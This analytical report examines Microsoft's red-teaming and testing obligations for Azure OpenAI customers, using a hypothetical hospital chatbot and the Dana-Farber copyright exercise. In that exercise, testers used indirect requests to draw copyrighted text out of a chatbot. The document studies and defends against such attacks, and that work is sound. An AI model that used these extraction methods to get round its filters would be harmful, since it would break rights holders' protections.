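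Such judgments deserve checking. In a note on the evaluation tools, Microsoft reports that it compared its automated judge's severity scores with human labellers' scores on 500 English texts for each type of content. The scores matched closely more often for sexual content and self-harm than for violence and hate. Microsoft recommends human review, but its cloud service removes the harmful prompts from the results. This protects staff from reading them but makes a doubtful success like the GPS navigator harder to check.

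An attack success rate counts as systematic measurement, as Microsoft's overview uses the term, if the customer keeps the attacks and the scoring the same. If Wardline's rate fell from 12% to 3% after a change to the metaprompt, the change probably helped against those attacks. But treating the rate as a measure of how common a harm is would be the mistake the guide warns against. Microsoft acknowledges that the agent's runs represent only an "adversarial population". A rate of 12% is therefore closer in kind to Lindqvist's 40 successes in 200 than to the six unsafe answers in 2,000.

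Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* (2026) describes two separate tools, the AI Red Teaming Agent for finding failures before an attacker does and the newer Safety Rubric Evaluators for measuring whether a safety control works. The evaluators turn a customer's policies into repeatable tests, with a language model as the judge. The hospital could write its dosing rules into an evaluator and run it on a random sample of clinicians' questions, with Marsh checking some of the scores.

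## What Microsoft expects of its customers

Although Microsoft has already done some testing, it gives customers three reasons to spend time and money testing again. Each application has a unique context, customers can correct default filters that don't suit their application, and they can report failures so that improvements can follow.

Microsoft adds in the guide's closing disclaimer that local law may impose other requirements, but it doesn't say when its advice would be insufficient. The hospital could follow all of the guide's advice with Wardline and still have to decide for itself whether it had done enough.

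The phrase "shared responsibility" comes from Microsoft's cloud security documentation, not from the guide. In that documentation, the company explains in more detail who should do what.

### The shared responsibility model

An organization that runs its own data centre is responsible for everything in it. When it moves to the cloud, the provider takes over some of the work, but Microsoft holds customers responsible for their data, devices, accounts and access rights whichever cloud service they buy.

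Microsoft divides an AI system into three layers. The platform layer contains the model, the infrastructure that runs it and the safety system that filters harmful inputs and outputs. The application layer is the product that people use, with its interface, plugins and connections to other data. The usage layer covers how people use the product, their training and the organization's rules on acceptable use.

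Azure OpenAI is a "platform as a service", so its customers fall between those who bring their own model and those who buy a finished product such as Copilot.

| Layer | Customer's own model on Microsoft's infrastructure | Azure OpenAI | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Mostly the customer | Mostly Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Application | Customer | Customer, with some controls from Microsoft | Microsoft |
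| Usage | Customer | Customer | Customer |

The hospital is therefore responsible for most of what could go wrong with Wardline, such as it reading pounds as kilograms or a doctor letting a visitor use her account. Microsoft is responsible if attackers break into the servers that run the model.

The division of responsibility is less clear for the model itself. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* states that the company shares responsibility with Azure AI customers for the design, tuning and integration of models, but also that these customers "own the design and implementation of AI models and applications". A hospital that chooses an OpenAI model and uses it unchanged, for example, has not designed any part of it.

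The three-layer model is mostly about security. Harmful content is addressed at the platform layer, where Microsoft's filters cover hate and other categories. At the application layer, Microsoft wants a safety system that protects against "malicious activities", and at the usage layer it lists access controls, monitoring and data protection. Microsoft doesn't assign anyone to check whether an ordinary answer is true or fair, so Rahman's discovery that Wardline calls some patients "difficult" would have no obvious place in the model.

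In the overview, which is broader than the security page, Microsoft describes mitigating AI risks in general as a shared responsibility and tells customers to validate what the AI produces. That makes the hospital responsible for wrong doses and unfair summaries, as it probably should be. But a manager who had read only the security page might conclude that red teaming was a job for Lindqvist alone.

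### Responsibility for agents

Microsoft now has a separate shared responsibility model for AI agents. According to the company's advice on securing AI in Azure, the model divides the security work on autonomous agents between Microsoft and the customer. Microsoft asks much more of customers in this advice than in the red teaming guide. It tells them to red-team continuously with PyRIT and the AI Red Teaming Agent, and to build these tests into their software release process. It also wants a person to approve high-risk actions, such as sending data outside the organization.

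The stakes are higher when an agent can act on its own because "mistakes propagate faster," according to Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth*. In its documentation for Foundry Agent Service, a product for building agents, Microsoft makes customers responsible for the agents they create, including for complying with the relevant laws and safety standards, even when they build those agents from Microsoft's catalogue or sample code.

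Microsoft's approach has two parties, a provider and a customer. Wardline involves at least three organizations: OpenAI trained the model, Microsoft hosts it and the hospital built the chatbot. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) has published a five-layer framework that includes guidance on third-party models, incident response and multi-agent systems. This finer division could help the three organizations decide who investigates when something goes wrong, but it also creates more boundaries they could dispute.

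### The Code of Conduct

The Microsoft Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct makes testing an obligation for everyone who builds on the company's AI services. In the April 2025 version, Microsoft requires customers to ensure that their applications are "tested thoroughly, continuously" and have appropriate human oversight, so that customers can find and mitigate undesirable behaviour. Microsoft's earlier *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* called for thorough testing but not continuous testing. Continuous testing makes sense because a model upgrade can cause an application to give wrong answers where it used to give right ones.

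Microsoft doesn't name red teaming in the code, say how much testing counts as thorough, or ask customers to submit their results, but it can withdraw the service from any customer it decides has broken the code. A hospital that had never tested Wardline would plainly be in breach, but one that had tested it for a weekend before launch couldn't be sure whether it had complied.

The code also lets customers generate banned content to evaluate and improve their own applications and safety systems. Red teams need this exception because they try to produce hate speech, instructions for self-harm and many other kinds of content that Microsoft otherwise bans, whatever a customer's filter settings. When customers test Microsoft's own generative AI services, they must also follow its rules for penetration testing (authorized hacking). They may use the harmful output only for internal evaluation and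 reporting, so Lindqvist can record successful attacks in the shared spreadsheet but probably can't present them in a conference talk. Customers also remain responsible for obeying any law on keeping, destroying or reporting the output.

Microsoft is more specific about autonomous systems. Customers must give people the means to monitor the system's actions, detect anomalies and intervene, especially when an action is sensitive or irreversible. Customers must also document the system's capabilities and limits. Having doctors confirm Wardline's cancellations would meet part of these requirements.

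### The Customer Copyright Commitment

Microsoft sets more detailed conditions for its Customer Copyright Commitment, a contractual promise to defend customers against certain intellectual property claims over AI output. When it extended the promise to Azure OpenAI, Microsoft said it would also pay any adverse judgments. Azure OpenAI customers have to meet the testing conditions because they can change the metaprompt and some of the filters, while customers who use a Copilot with a fixed safety system are exempt from them.

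Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists the conditions, most of which took effect on 1 December 2023. The application's metaprompt must direct the model to prevent copyright infringement. The customer must evaluate the application with tests designed to detect third-party content, deal with any "significant ongoing reproduction" that the tests reveal, and keep a report of the results and mitigations. If the customer asks Microsoft to defend it against a claim, it must hand over the report and show that it met all the relevant conditions.

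Microsoft also requires particular filters for some uses. For open-ended writing, customers must block jailbreaks and text that matches protected material. For code, they can have matches flagged instead of blocked, but then they must comply with any licence the filter cites. When Microsoft adds a condition for an existing service, customers normally have six months to comply.

Microsoft names guided red teaming and systematic measurement as examples of acceptable evaluations, and it also accepts any "equivalent approach". It links to its red-teaming guidance, so advice on choosing testers and keeping records can affect whether Microsoft pays a customer's legal bill. But a customer could keep its protection through systematic measurement alone.

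The guide urges customers to test the base model, but the copyright conditions don't require them to test Microsoft's services directly. The difference is reasonable, since the conditions set a minimum for one risk in the finished product, while the guide covers finding harms of every kind. Still, a hospital that did only what the conditions require would skip the test in which Marsh asked the base model about a child's dose.

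Another condition seems to conflict with copyright red teaming. JD Supra's *Microsoft Publishes First Responsible AI Transparency Report* quotes Microsoft's promise as covering customers who are "not deliberately trying to generate infringing content", but a copyright test deliberately tries to do so. Microsoft could hardly treat tests it requires as a breach, but a careful customer would still keep the test outputs separate from anything it publishes.

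Berry (2025), an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, expects few customers to meet the conditions for copyright protection. He adds that complying with Microsoft's AI terms will probably mean paying for additional services and training employees.

### The Dana-Farber exercise

*Red Teaming for Generative AI, Report on a Copyright-Focused Exercise* (Wen, Nalawade and colleagues, 2025) describes how one Azure OpenAI customer, the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, tested its chatbot for copyright problems. The institute had built the chatbot, GPT4DFCI, for internal use in research and operations. It decided to run the test because so many of its staff used the chatbot, because research was part of its mission, and because it wanted to benefit from the Customer Copyright Commitment.

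On 18 November 2024, 42 people spent two hours trying to extract protected text, some in the room and others by video. They came from hospitals, universities, government bodies and companies, including Microsoft. The organizers had invited them for their expertise in generative AI, offensive security, benchmarking or medical informatics, and divided them into four teams of about ten with a mix of professions and career stages. The institute's AI governance committee exempted them from its usual rules on using the chatbot for those two hours only.

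The teams attacked the production version, with its normal filters and logging. Their targets were two famous novels, two paywalled news articles, two well-known scientific papers and a set of access-restricted clinical notes. The organizers favoured material that the models had probably seen in training.

| Material | Reported rate of reproduction | Attempts listed in the supplement | What the chatbot did |
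|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 23% | 25 | Reproduced a dedication and short passages |
| News articles | 0% | 5 | Refused direct requests, but wrote a new article on the same subject |
| Scientific papers | 0% | 11 | Gave summaries and explanations |
| Clinical notes | 0% | 12 | Reformatted the notes (67%) or refused on privacy grounds (33%) |

Wen and colleagues report 156 attempts, but the supplement lists only 53, and a few of those are greetings or small talk. The 23% can't come from the 25 listed attempts on novels, because five successes would make 20% and six would make 24%. Going by the descriptions, only three of the 25 produced word-for-word English text from a novel, and two of those produced the same dedication.

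The zeros also offer limited reassurance. Going by the supplement's summaries, none of the 11 listed prompts about scientific papers was an explicit request for a passage. When the chatbot wrote its own news article, the testers had difficulty telling whether it had copied anything.

Like Lindqvist's 20%, the 23% figure would not be a rate for ordinary use, even if the records were complete. The testers targeted books that the model had probably memorized, and staff at a cancer centre presumably seldom ask about novels. The exercise showed that the chatbot could reproduce protected text and that indirect requests worked better than direct ones.

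In response, Dana-Farber added an instruction to the chatbot's metaprompt to avoid copyright infringement. The change went into production in January 2025, 13 months after Microsoft had made such an instruction a condition of its copyright protection. If GPT4DFCI had no equivalent instruction before, as the paper implies, the institute may have lacked the protection it wanted for as long as the chatbot had been running under those terms. A lawyer could have found that gap by checking the list of conditions, without any testers.

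The exercise followed the guide's advice on recruitment well. The team was mixed and included outsiders, and it tested the version that staff actually use. The exercise had no testers chosen simply as ordinary users and no open-ended round, but neither omission matters much when the organizers already know which harm they are looking for.

The main weakness was too little repeated testing. Participants averaged fewer than four attempts each, 156 in total, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that two hours was too short to test each kind of material exhaustively. They don't report a second round with the new instruction in place, so it is unclear whether it made any difference. Testing with and without the instruction, as the guide advises for each mitigation, would have shown this.

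Azure OpenAI customers who want the copyright protection must evaluate their applications for copied text and keep a report. They can use a method other than red teaming, and the copyright conditions don't set a timetable for repeating the tests. The Code of Conduct requires customers to test continuously, whether or not they want the protection, and lets them choose the method. Wen and colleagues are therefore partly right when they conclude that institutions should red-team regularly and that, for customers who want the protection, this is "not only advised, but it is required".

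### Context, expertise and access

Microsoft's argument from context works for most of the harms in a product like Wardline. Microsoft's testers couldn't have known that this hospital records weights in pounds, or that its emergency doctors need to ask about toxic doses. The argument is weaker for copyright. Whether a model has memorized a famous novel has almost nothing to do with the hospital that uses it, so Microsoft or OpenAI could run those tests once for all customers. Customers would then only have to check what their own metaprompts, filters and documents changed.

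Microsoft also has far more expertise than a hospital organizing its first exercise, and better access to the models. In its explanation of the three layers, Microsoft acknowledges the problem of expertise by recommending that organizations start with finished products such as Copilot and move to Azure OpenAI only for needs those products don't meet. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't help a hospital that needs a specialized chatbot and has no security staff to spare.

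In July 2023, Microsoft committed to having its own high-risk systems red-teamed before deployment by qualified experts from outside the product team, and to sharing summaries with key stakeholders "as appropriate" (Microsoft, 2023). It doesn't ask the same of customers, even those who build medical chatbots.

A hospital could bring Wardline under Microsoft's internal rules by paying the company to build it, because the Responsible AI Standard covers custom systems. Such systems made up nearly 30% of the more than 450 Sensitive Use cases that Microsoft reviewed between July 2025 and June 2026. If the hospital built the chatbot itself, patients would face the same risks, but the hospital would have to arrange its own review.

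Microsoft could narrow the gap by giving customers more of its test results for each base model, including the harms that still get past the filters. Hospitals could then spend their few hours of testing on doses and summaries. The company is introducing new templates in 2026 for the documents that describe its models, platforms and applications, and these would be a natural place for the results.

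The conditions are strictest where Microsoft's money is at risk. To keep its copyright protection, the hospital must be able to produce a report on whether Wardline copies other people's work. Neither the guide nor the Code of Conduct requires a similar report on whether Wardline gives children the right dose. The hospital should write one anyway, because it would need that evidence if a patient were harmed.
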